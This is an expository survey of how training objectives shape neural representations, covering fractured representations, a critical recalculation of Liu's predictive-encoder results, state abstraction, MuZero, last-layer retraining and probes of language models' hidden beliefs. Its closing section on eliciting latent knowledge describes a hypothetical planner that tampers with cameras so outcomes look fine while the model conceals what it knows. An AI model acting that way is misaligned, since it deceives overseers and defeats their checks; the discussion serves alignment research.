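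They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because it stores the same regularity several times in disconnected pieces, such as one for each side of the skull, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, and they hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective usually produces the fractured and entangled kind. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests this may be because unified factored representations are rare among those that solve a given problem.

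The trained network looked only slightly more orderly when Kumar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. They tried this because single units are only one way of dividing up a layer's activity, and the network might have been well organised under another. They also varied weights in random directions, which avoids favouring single units, and the Picbreeder skull again changed in meaningful ways while the trained one did not. Networks with only the standard ReLU units were fractured too, which addresses the possible objection that the fracture came from unusual units such as sine functions.

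A harder objection is that the two networks were selected in very different ways. At every generation, Picbreeder altered the networks at random and people kept those whose pictures they liked. A network whose picture became unrecognisable after small changes would tend to leave few descendants. The trained network only had to match one finished picture, so its training did not reward keeping that picture recognisable when the weights changed. This difference helps explain the contrast between the networks, and it suggests that the selection process matters more than gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, given target pictures instead of human choices, produced more bloated networks than the originals.

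They also point to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to bring some of this regularity to ordinary training by adding a second objective, based on a model of regular representations, that rewards a network for having similar representations.

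The skulls' implications for causes are less clear. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as ones that match on observed data but disagree under intervention. That description fits the location rule for stars and moons, but the two skull networks draw effectively the same picture, and changing the coordinates only produces another pixel of it. Their outputs diverge when someone changes their weights. The comparison is therefore evidence about how easily a network could learn something new, such as a skull with its mouth open. It does not show that a fractured network would make more mistakes on its original task.

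The evidence from large language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, how many items someone has with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. They infer that GPT-3 added differently depending on the objects. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects were, which they say could mean that it had unified its arithmetic, or only that it had more examples to cover the gaps. If a failure supports the hypothesis and a later success does not count against it, tests of behaviour alone cannot settle the question. Unexpected failures in very capable systems, such as strong Go programs losing to odd strategies, raise the same difficulty.

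Studies of the models' internals are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite a later analysis of the Othello model from the previous section, which found that the model worked out the board position using many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a piece had just been played on the square A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 were occupied. The model therefore gives some support to both sides, because it encoded the state of the board and used it to predict moves, but computed that state through a collection of special cases.

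### Liu's argument that prediction favours the wrong variables

So far, the causal representation has at least been able to tie with the others. Liu argues that it can lose, because predicting a whole situation rewards a learner for tracking whatever is easiest to predict. Liu divides the situation into a system s, which people want to model, and an environment e, which is everything else. In the simplest version, each is a single number that changes at every step:

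next s = a·s + c·e + noise

next e = b·e + noise

The numbers a and b determine how strongly s and e persist, and c determines how much e affects s. Liu calls the dynamics linear-Gaussian because all the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed.

A linear encoder compresses the pair into one number, y, by multiplying s and e by fixed weights and adding the results. The squares of the two weights must sum to 1. The learner's task is to predict the next value of y from the current one. With the best linear prediction, the average squared error is

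R = V − C²/V,

where V is the variance of y and C is the covariance between successive values of y.

Liu states in Theorem 1 that, for some stable dynamics, every linear encoder with the lowest possible error gives more weight to e than to s. A corollary extends the argument to larger networks. If a linear encoder has lower error than the one that reads only s, then allowing more complicated encoders can lower the minimum error further but cannot make the s-only encoder the best. Liu concludes that scaling up a predictive model cannot restore the causal representation.

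The theorem's proof relies on an example with a = 0.05, b = 0.98 and c = −0.90. The noise variance is 0.05 for s and 0.10 for e. The encoder that reads only s has an error of 0.174, and one that reads only e has an error of 0.100. Liu finds the minimum error, about 0.074, by rotating the weights 43.7 degrees from s towards e.

### Recalculating the counterexample

Liu's matrices are enough to check what this optimal encoder does. The paper gives the variances of s and e, but not the variance of the optimal encoder or the percentage of variance that each encoder predicts. The table below adds new calculations of these, along with the encoder that predicts the largest share of y's own variance.

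| Encoder | Weight on s | Weight on e | Variance of y | Prediction error | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only s | 1 | 0 | 2.312 | 0.174 | 92.5% |
| Reads only e | 0 | 1 | 2.525 | 0.100 | 96.0% |
| Liu's optimum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |
| Largest share predicted | 0.48 | −0.88 | 4.441 | 0.117 | 97.4% |

Liu's optimal encoder predicts almost nothing. In this example, s and e have a correlation of about −0.97, so adding them in nearly equal proportions mostly cancels them. The result varies so little that even always guessing its average would produce small errors. Liu notes that 43.7 degrees is also the direction in which y varies least and takes this to mean that a penalty on variance would reinforce the problem, but it also means that the encoder achieves the lowest error by being nearly constant.

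The example also contradicts part of Theorem 1, which requires the optimum to give more weight to e than to s. The optimum gives 0.72 to s and 0.69 to e. The formal version in Liu's supplement states only that the best encoder is not the s-only one, which the example does establish. Theorem 1's stronger statement is still true, because other examples satisfy it. If s and e are unrelated and persist equally, but s is noisier, the best encoder uses only e, again because e varies less. Measuring s in larger units would make its numbers smaller, which could reverse the result without any change in the world.

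Comparing shares of variance removes this dependence on units and gives Liu's general argument some support, because the encoder that predicts the largest share of its own variance has nearly twice as much weight on e as on s. But the s-only encoder predicts 92.5% of its own variance, so the advantage of weighting e more heavily is much smaller than the difference in raw error suggests.

The claim that e is non-causal is also questionable. Raising e by one unit lowers the next value of s by 0.9, while raising s by one unit raises its own next value by only 0.05. If the outcome is what happens to s, e is its main cause. Liu's own figures support this, since the best encoder for predicting the next s encodes almost nothing but e and has an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for the s-only encoder. Liu presents this as the failure "in its sharpest form", because the encoder tracks the environment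 even when the target is the system. But the encoder resembles a system in the hospital example that reads the exposure record to predict infection.

### The neural-network experiments

Liu also trained networks on 539 versions of these dynamics, with five random seeds for each, for a total of 2,695 runs. Each network had 64 hidden units and compressed s and e into one number. Liu defines causal fidelity as the encoder's sensitivity to s divided by the sum of its sensitivities to s and e. It is 1 for an encoder that responds only to s and 0 for one that responds only to e. Mean causal fidelity was 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs exceeded 0.70.

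A fidelity of 0.49 means that the networks responded almost equally to both variables. Untrained networks would score close to this too, because random weights favour neither input on average. The dynamics had some effect, since the averages for individual configurations ranged from 0.375 to 0.786, but the overall mean is not evidence that the networks preferred the environment.

The networks may have reduced their error simply by making their outputs smaller. The linear encoders' weights had a fixed total size, but the description of the networks mentions no such limit. Without one, dividing a network's output by 12 would divide its squared error by 144, a 99.3% reduction, without changing what the network encodes. Liu reports that the networks' error was on average 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder's and treats this as a sign of a much more predictive representation, but smaller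 outputs could account for the whole difference. If a network can approach zero error this way, training also does little to make it encode either s or e more than the other, which would fit a fidelity near one half.

The description of these runs is also inconsistent. According to it, Liu kept only configurations in which the absolute value of the coupling c was less than 1 minus the larger of the two persistence values. But the configuration with the highest fidelity has persistence values of 0.90 and 0.95, which limit the coupling to less than 0.05 in absolute value. Its coupling is −0.95, so it should have been excluded.

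Liu also let s depend on 10, 50 or 100 environment variables and optimised linear encoders. The reported fidelity was around 10⁻⁸, and with 100 variables the best encoder had an error 92% lower than the s-only one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the set-up. With 10 variables and the strongest coupling Liu tested, the variance of s works out at about 0.49. The s-only encoder's error cannot exceed that, so neither can the difference between its error and the best encoder's, yet Liu reports an average difference of 0.60. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result only weakly supports the claim that the problem grows with scale.

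In the last experiment, a slowly varying environment pushed a Duffing oscillator, a system in which the force pulling it back towards rest grows faster than its displacement. Liu trained recurrent networks, which update an internal memory at each step, on the values of both. Of these networks, 51 learned to predict both the oscillator and the environment, and 49 learned to predict only the oscillator. Liu called a network environment-dominant if one of its memory units correlated more strongly with the environment than any unit did with the oscillator. This was true of 55% of the first group and 24% of the second.

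The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the correlations behind it were almost equal, with a ratio mostly between 0.99 and 1.05 in both groups. If a network counts as environment-dominant only when the ratio is above 1.05, the counts fall to 1 of 51 and 0 of 49. Liu acknowledges that this evidence is weak and relies more on what happened when the environment changed.

For that test, Liu made the environment return to its average three times as fast and doubled the size of its random fluctuations. The median error became 1.82 times its old value for networks that predicted both variables and 1.00 times for those that predicted only the oscillator. Liu interprets this as fragility in the first group's representations. But the first group also had to predict the environment, and even a network that knew the equations perfectly could not predict the added noise. In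 Liu's units, the noise variance is 0.09 for the oscillator and rises from 0.04 to 0.16 for the environment, so a perfect predictor's total error would rise from 0.13 to 0.25, a factor of 1.92. Its error on the oscillator alone would not change. The test therefore provides no evidence that the first group had worse representations. A fairer test would compare how well both groups predict the oscillator after the change.

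Liu's remaining case supports a narrower claim than a structural limit on learning. When an objective scores predictions of every variable alike, a representation too small to hold them all may leave out the ones people care about. Liu's linear and feedforward encoders could hold only one number. An encoder that held two could keep both s and e, and if the objective scored both, dropping either would bring no benefit. The recurrent networks had 32 memory units, and their strongest correlations with the oscillator and the environment were nearly the same.

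## The view that a representation keeps only what its objective rewards

Liu's linear encoders could represent only one number, so they had to leave some information out. Other researchers attribute missing information to the objective rather than the encoder's size. In their view, the only distinctions training is sure to preserve are those the proxy rewards, however large the network is.

Much of the supporting theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. Theorists in that field have long asked how much of a situation an agent can ignore without losing reward.

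### What an agent can afford to ignore

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares state abstractions, which are rules for treating several states as one. The strictest rule keeps the dynamics by merging two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and the same chance of moving to each group of merged states. A looser rule keeps the action values, which are the total rewards an agent can expect if it takes a given action and then acts optimally. The loosest rule keeps only the best action.

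Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors. In both, the best action is to walk to the end, where there are 10 coins in the left corridor and 1 in the right. An abstraction that keeps only the best action can merge the corridors and still express the best policy, which is to go left and then walk. But an agent that learns by estimating values would give the merged corridors a single value, so going left and going right would look equally good. An abstraction that keeps action values must separate the corridors, because walking is worth 10 coins in one and 1 in the other.

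A third corridor leads equally often to a room with 20 coins or to an empty room. It is worth 10 coins on average, so an abstraction that keeps action values can merge it with the left corridor, while one that keeps the dynamics cannot. An agent that maximises its average number of coins loses nothing by the merger. The two corridors are very different for an owner who mainly wants the agent never to return without coins, but training on the average does not reward the agent for telling them apart.

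Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a grid world with four variables: the agent's horizontal and vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour or the counter by taking a penalty, but doing so never helps. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour, so an abstraction that keeps all action values needs both the colour and the position, while one that keeps the best action and its value needs only the position. The horizontal position alone determines the best action, but standard planning methods that use only this variable produce a worse policy. Methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, may still succeed.

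### Models that are right only about value

Some agents plan with a model of their environment, and such a model can also leave things out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which a wrong model is as useful as the true one. A model here consists of the expected rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The model then gives each state s a new number,

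T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = the expected value of r(s, A) + γv(S′),

where A is the action that π chooses, r(s, A) is the reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a discount on the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T<sub>π</sub>v for every policy and function in those sets.

In the third corridor, let v be the number of coins in the next room. The true model gives an even chance of 0 or 20. A false model in which the corridor always leads to a room with 10 coins gives v the same average, so the two models are value equivalent for this v. They stop being equivalent if the set of functions also includes one that is 1 for an empty room and 0 otherwise, because its average is 0.5 under the true model and 0 under the false one.

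A single value function therefore constrains a model very little. In an environment with 100 states, describing where one action leads from one state takes 99 independent probabilities, and getting one average right can leave as many as 98 of them free. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must be right about the environment's transitions. The two views disagree mostly about how much of this range of policies, functions and goals ordinary training covers.

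Grimm and colleagues see the freedom as an advantage, since a small model can devote its capacity to whatever affects the agent's decisions. They also prove that when a limited class of models includes one that is value equivalent to the true environment, the model in that class that best predicts the next state may be a different one that gets the values wrong. Their proof is stronger support than Liu's experiments for the claim that a prediction objective can use up limited capacity on the wrong things.

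### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, and also plays Atari games. One of its networks turns the current position into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates how good a hidden state is and which moves look promising. To choose a move, MuZero uses this learned model to search through possible sequences of moves.

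During training, MuZero runs its learned model several steps along a recorded game. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted policies with those from its search, and the predicted values with later rewards or the final result. It is not trained to predict the next board or screen. The transitions between hidden states have no target of their own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, so they can take any form that leads to the right rewards, values and policies.

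*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of this loss as training a model to be value equivalent. Such a model guarantees optimal planning only if it gives the right values for every deterministic policy. But MuZero learns from games played by its own policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model evaluates other policies.

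They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in a deterministic simulation and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment would give. Predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agents' own policies. The errors were also larger for sequences the agents were less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. The pattern was less clear in Breakout, possibly because that test covered only five steps.

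MuZero's search normally favours moves to which its policy network assigns high probability. He et al. ran the search without this guidance and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that any success had to come from the model. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but far less than the same search using the true rules. The policy network usually keeps MuZero's search among moves for which the model is accurate, so the model's errors elsewhere have less effect.

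A model that is reliable only where its objective rewarded accuracy would behave this way. But a model trained to predict every pixel would also have had few training examples of moves the agent rarely makes, and He and colleagues did not train one for comparison. Their results show that a strong player can have a poor model of its environment, but not how much the choice of objective contributed to the model's errors.

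Other researchers have added a reconstruction objective to MuZero. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that this made the model more faithful to the environment but did not fundamentally change what planning contributed. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained versions with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. The decoder made little difference to playing strength overall. In Breakout, for example, the average score was 359 with it and 383 without it.

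The decoded Go boards were accurate at first but blurred as the model predicted further ahead. The Atari screens were worse, and in Breakout the ball was missing. The agent could hardly have scored so well without information about the ball, so its hidden state probably contained some that the decoder failed to draw. The ball takes up only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely affects a reconstruction score, although failing to hit it can lose the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it leaves out something that affects reward.

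### When the loss rewards the wrong value

An objective designed to preserve values can still reward a model for getting them wrong. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analysed a family of losses that includes MuZero's and found that this problem arises when the model picks the next state at random, as a model of a random environment might.

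Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to one worth 0 otherwise, so its average value is 6. In a simple version of the loss, the penalty is the squared difference between the value of the state the model picks and the value of the state that follows. A model with the correct probabilities picks the wrong state 48% of the time, for an average penalty of 48. A model that always picks the state worth 10 is wrong only 40% of the time, for an average penalty of 40. Training would therefore favour the second model, which overestimates the action's value by 4.

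Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's own samples, which is 24 for the correct model and 0 for the other. The penalties become 24 and 40, so the correct model now has the lower penalty. Deterministic models, which the original MuZero uses, do not need the correction because they can predict a single hidden state with a value of 6. Voelcker and colleagues also show that the MuZero loss can produce wrong value estimates for individual states even with a perfect stochastic model. They recommend learning those values with a separate loss.

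### Objectives that use no reward

Some systems learn a representation from recorded experience before they learn to act on it. Their first objective often involves mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rakelly and colleagues compared three such objectives:

- Forward information is what the current representation and the action together reveal about the next representation.
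- State-only information is what the current representation reveals about a later one when the action is unknown.
- Inverse information is what a later representation adds to the current one in revealing which action the agent took.

Maximising forward information provably gives a representation sufficient for the best policy under any reward function, provided that the agent sees the whole state, its data cover every state and training finds the true maximum. Even under these assumptions, the other two objectives can merge states that require different actions.

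A variant of their four-state example shows how this happens with state-only information. A robot alternates between junctions and rooms. At the first junction, a left turn leads to a room with a charger and a right turn leads to an empty room. At the second junction, the directions are reversed. From either room, the robot goes to one of the two junctions at random. While collecting data, it turns left and right equally often, so it visits all four places equally often.

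If the representation separates all four places, the next place has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current place reduces this to 1 bit. The state-only information is the difference, 1 bit. If the representation merges the junctions, the next place has only 1.5 bits of uncertainty, because half the time it is "junction". Knowing the current place reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, so the state-only information is again 1 bit. But a robot that cannot tell the junctions apart reaches the charger only half the time.

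| Representation | State-only information | Forward information | Best chance of reaching the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions separate | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 100% |
| Junctions merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |

Forward information takes the turn into account, so it is higher when the representation shows which junction the robot was at.

Rakelly and colleagues then trained neural networks on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 steps of random play, trained an encoder on each objective, and froze each encoder before training an agent to use it. The player controls the paddle but not the fruit, so an encoder can satisfy the inverse information objective without keeping the fruit's position. Networks trained to predict that position from the inverse encoder's output made large errors, and agents using this encoder learned more slowly and scored lower.

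In another version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action could open or close it, so during random play its current state gave no information about its next state. The state-only encoder lost the gripper's state, and predicting that state from the encoder's output was only about as accurate as chance. Agents using forward information did at least as well as agents that learned their representations from the game's rewards alone. When Rakelly and colleagues added random coloured circles to the background, the insufficient objectives did even worse.

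Forward information has a different drawback, since the representation must keep everything predictable, including details that no task needs. Leaving out the reference to uncertainty about the next state would be worse. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an encoder giving every situation the same number can predict its own next output perfectly. That encoder would score zero on forward information, because a constant has no uncertainty to reduce. Liu's best linear encoder was nearly constant.

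### When success on the proxy is enough

Suppose each situation has one best action for the outcome and one best action for the proxy. A representation can support the best policy for the outcome only if it distinguishes any two situations whose best actions for the outcome differ. Perfect performance on the proxy guarantees only that it distinguishes situations whose best actions for the proxy differ. Nayebi's theorem on aliasing gives a similar guarantee for the bets in his tests. If actions can tie for best, merging situations is harmless as long as one action is among the best in all of them.

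A perfect proxy score therefore guarantees a good enough representation only when the best action for the proxy determines the best action for the outcome. The guarantee fails if, for example, two boards in a dice game show the same faces and have the same best choice for the proxy but different best choices for the outcome.

The smallest example uses two independent fair bits, a and b. The proxy rewards a system for reporting the value of a, but the outcome people want is the correct value of a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the system's representation is one bit that copies a.

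| a | b | Code | Best answer for the proxy | Best answer for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system identifies a correctly every time, but for each value of the code, the best answer for the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any rule that uses only the code will therefore be right 50% of the time. More training examples would not help, because the code is already perfect for the proxy.

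Replacing accuracy with log loss, which helped in the hospital example, would not help here, because b never changes the probability of a. The code contains a, which is a cause of the outcome because flipping a always flips a XOR b. But without b, knowing a gives no information about the outcome.

One proxy can disagree with the outcome much more often than another and still produce a better representation. If people wanted the opposite of a, a system trained to name a would be wrong every time. Its representation would still be sufficient, because reversing the final answer would make it right every time. How often a system's current answers match the outcome is therefore a poor guide to whether its representation could support better ones.

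### Networks that keep more than they need

One objection is that real networks, like Sevetlidis's wider ones, often keep detail that their objective does not require. A large network trained to output a could easily also encode b, because its random starting weights would pass on some information about both bits and the proxy would not penalise keeping it.

This is a good reason not to infer that information is missing just because the proxy did not reward it, but it does not guarantee that the information is there. Rakelly and colleagues' encoders were also neural networks, and they lost information about the fruit or the gripper when their objectives did not require it. Many training procedures, including MuZero's, also add a small penalty for large weights, which slightly favors dropping information that serves no purpose. If a network lost b during training, its proxy score would not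 change, so the developers could not detect the loss from the score.

The decoder experiments on MuZero do not show how much unrewarded information it keeps. Guei and colleagues trained the whole system to reconstruct its observations, so the objective rewarded the information the decoder recovered. A fairer test would be to train MuZero without the decoder, freeze it, and measure what a probe could recover from its hidden states.

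Surplus information may also be stored in a form that is hard to use. If a network stores a and b as two separate numbers, retraining a linear last layer can get at most three of the four cases of a XOR b right. Replacing that layer with a network that has one nonlinear hidden layer could get all four right.

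## The view that the right structure is learned and then not used

When a network keeps useful information in an accessible form, a developer may be able to correct its decisions without changing its representation. At the second hospital, for example, refitting the final step is enough to correct a system that encodes both the stamp and exposure. Some researchers think many real failures are like this one. They think the representation is often better than the behaviour suggests, and that the fault lies in how the system uses it to make decisions.

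### Replacing the last layer

An image classifier typically has many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, followed by a last layer that scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) froze the earlier layers of trained classifiers and replaced only the last one.

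One of the main tests was Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. The classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In training, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, and only 240 of the 4,795 images break this pattern. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird type and background.

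After ordinary training, average accuracy was 98.1% but worst-group accuracy was only 74.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a new last layer on about 500 images, with equal numbers from each group, meaning each combination of label and background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that trains the whole network and needs to know the group of every training image. Average accuracy fell to 94.2%. This average weights each group by its share of the training images, where the background predicts the label well, so relying less on the background lowers it.

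Kirichenko and colleagues examined what the original classifiers had learned about birds by testing them on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds and backgrounds scored 94% on the grey-background images, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

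"Not used" is too strong a description, because the original classifiers did use the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two conflicted, the background could outweigh the bird. The hospital system trained on log loss fails in the same way, because exposure affects its probabilities but the stamp determines its classifications.

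### Where the useful features came from

Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To see how much this pretraining mattered, they repeated the experiment without it, and also with an ImageNet network in which they trained only a new last layer. They did the same for a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, where gender is the shortcut and blond men make up 1% of the data.

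| Training of the earlier layers | Birds, original last layer | Birds, new last layer | Hair, original last layer | Hair, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The task only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet features alone reached 88.7%, so they already contained most of what the new last layer needed before the network had seen any Waterbirds images. Without ImageNet, the new layer did little better than guessing, so the Waterbirds result is weak evidence that training on a flawed proxy teaches a network the right features. The hair task is better evidence, because networks trained on it alone reached 85.0%.

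Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of two digits, one of two items of clothing or one of two vehicles, depending on the dataset. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. When the match was perfect, the networks relied on the top half and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well when it showed digits or clothing, but not vehicles.

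A further comparison weakens this evidence of hidden knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks on the top half alone, then gave them a new last layer for the bottom half. These networks reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, so general features for recognising shapes were apparently enough. The networks trained on both halves, with the halves perfectly matched, clearly beat these scores only on digits, where they reached 99%.

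When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of images, the networks beat the comparison on all three kinds of picture. The shortcut sometimes failed in those cases, so the objective rewarded learning the bottom half. This agrees with the view that objectives determine what a representation is sure to keep. It also suggests that a small reward for the right feature can be enough to get that feature into the representation, even when the reward is too small to make the network rely on it.

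Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found a similar gap when the whole style of the images changed. They trained networks on several collections of pictures and tested them on a collection the networks had not seen. When they froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on data that included examples from the new collection, accuracy improved by about 10–15% over the best existing methods. This was usually close to the accuracy of training the whole network with the same examples, though on a few collections it was about 5% lower. Networks with only their initial pretraining did not do as well, so here the training on the other collections had helped. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that a representation can be sufficient even if its features mean nothing to people.

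*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) later reported a similar gain on Waterbirds. In a set of skin-lesion images, accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions without a patch in the picture, rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly. A classifier that had only become more likely to answer "malignant" when there was no patch would show the same pattern, so part of the gain may not come from better use of the lesion itself.

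Some failures also arise in layers before the last one. ImageNet classifiers tend to follow an object's texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such classifier on images with altered textures, which raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images gave a share of 81.4%.

Retraining on balanced data also requires knowing what the shortcut is and collecting examples in which it fails. In a later version of their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues describe a method by Qiu and others that avoids balanced data by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong. The method still needs some examples that expose the shortcut.

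### Language models that know more than they play

A language model has no separate last layer for playing a game, so researchers cannot isolate the decision as neatly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) instead compared what a probe could read from a model's internal state, what the model said when asked, and what it then did. They studied three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

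In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent plays A. The second is a form of poker with three players and 20 cards, in which each player has one hidden card. The third is The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word. Every player gives a one-word clue, and the players then try to identify the one who does not know the word.

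Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the true values of the hidden quantities from the model's internal state just before it chose an action. The probes' estimates, which they call the model's internal beliefs, were more accurate than its stated beliefs about the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The exception was the secret word. They had no trained probe for it and instead compared the internal state with the model's representation of each candidate word.

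A probe can infer things itself, so Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the payoffs, past moves and other information in Llama's prompt. Unlike the probe, this predictor could not predict the equilibrium better than chance, and it also failed to identify which of two described types the opponent belonged to. For these quantities, Llama's internal state must contain something a linear predictor cannot get from the raw information. But the predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, because counting how often the opponent has played A gives a good estimate.

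This matters because Sobotka and colleagues used the opponent's strategy to measure how well the models turned beliefs into actions. Suppose A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 otherwise, while B always gives 5. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, A earns 6.2 points on average, so a player who knows the opponent's strategy should always choose A. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given each internal belief and compared its payoff with the model's own.

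The best action would have scored more in about 95% of games, but that figure counts any shortfall, however small, because the comparison used the probabilities the model gave to both actions. A model that chose A with probability 0.99 in the example would average 6.188 points instead of 6.2, and the game would still count toward the 95%. With two actions, the 95% mostly measures how often the internal belief identified the right one.

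Llama clearly played much worse than it could have. Its play covered 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. Acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, bringing it to about 97.5%. However, someone who counted the opponent's moves could have done nearly as well as the probe, so Llama may only have failed to use the information in its prompt, without having formed a belief from it.

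Llama played badly partly because of a bias towards the letter A, which was unrelated to its beliefs about the opponent. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but usually a much lower probability when it was called B. Swapping the labels showed that the bias was towards the letter and not towards whichever option came first.

Sobotka and colleagues put the models' internal beliefs into the prompt, which should have fixed the problem if it were only that those beliefs failed to reach the decision. The models' actions changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. The models also seem to have had trouble working out which action a belief favoured. This supports the general claim that failures can occur after the representation is formed, but it also implies that they are harder to repair than a badly weighted last layer.

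The representations were also flawed. For the larger models, probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they played A, but less than 65% when the model also had to track two kinds of round. Over longer games, the internal beliefs responded less and less to new evidence.

Newer models do better on at least some of these tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly stopped preferring one letter. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without such reasoning, got payoffs close to those of the best response to its stated beliefs. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of these games and in 28.1% of games with three actions. Sobotka and colleagues had no access to these models' internal states, so they could not tell whether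 the models' internal beliefs were still better than their stated ones.

### Getting a system to report what it represents

If a system's internal state is more accurate than its answers, people would like to read that state directly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this may be hard when nobody can check the truth. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has happened. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the camera images correctly, but it outputs only the predicted images.

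Christiano, in a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives a more ordinary example of such hidden knowledge. A video model may work out the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. The problem is to train a system that honestly reports what it represents, even when people could not have found this out themselves.

A simple strategy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions. People choose scenes they understand, ask questions such as whether a painting is still on the wall, and train the reporter to give the answers they would give. They hope it learns to translate the internal state into words and keeps doing so in scenes they do not understand.

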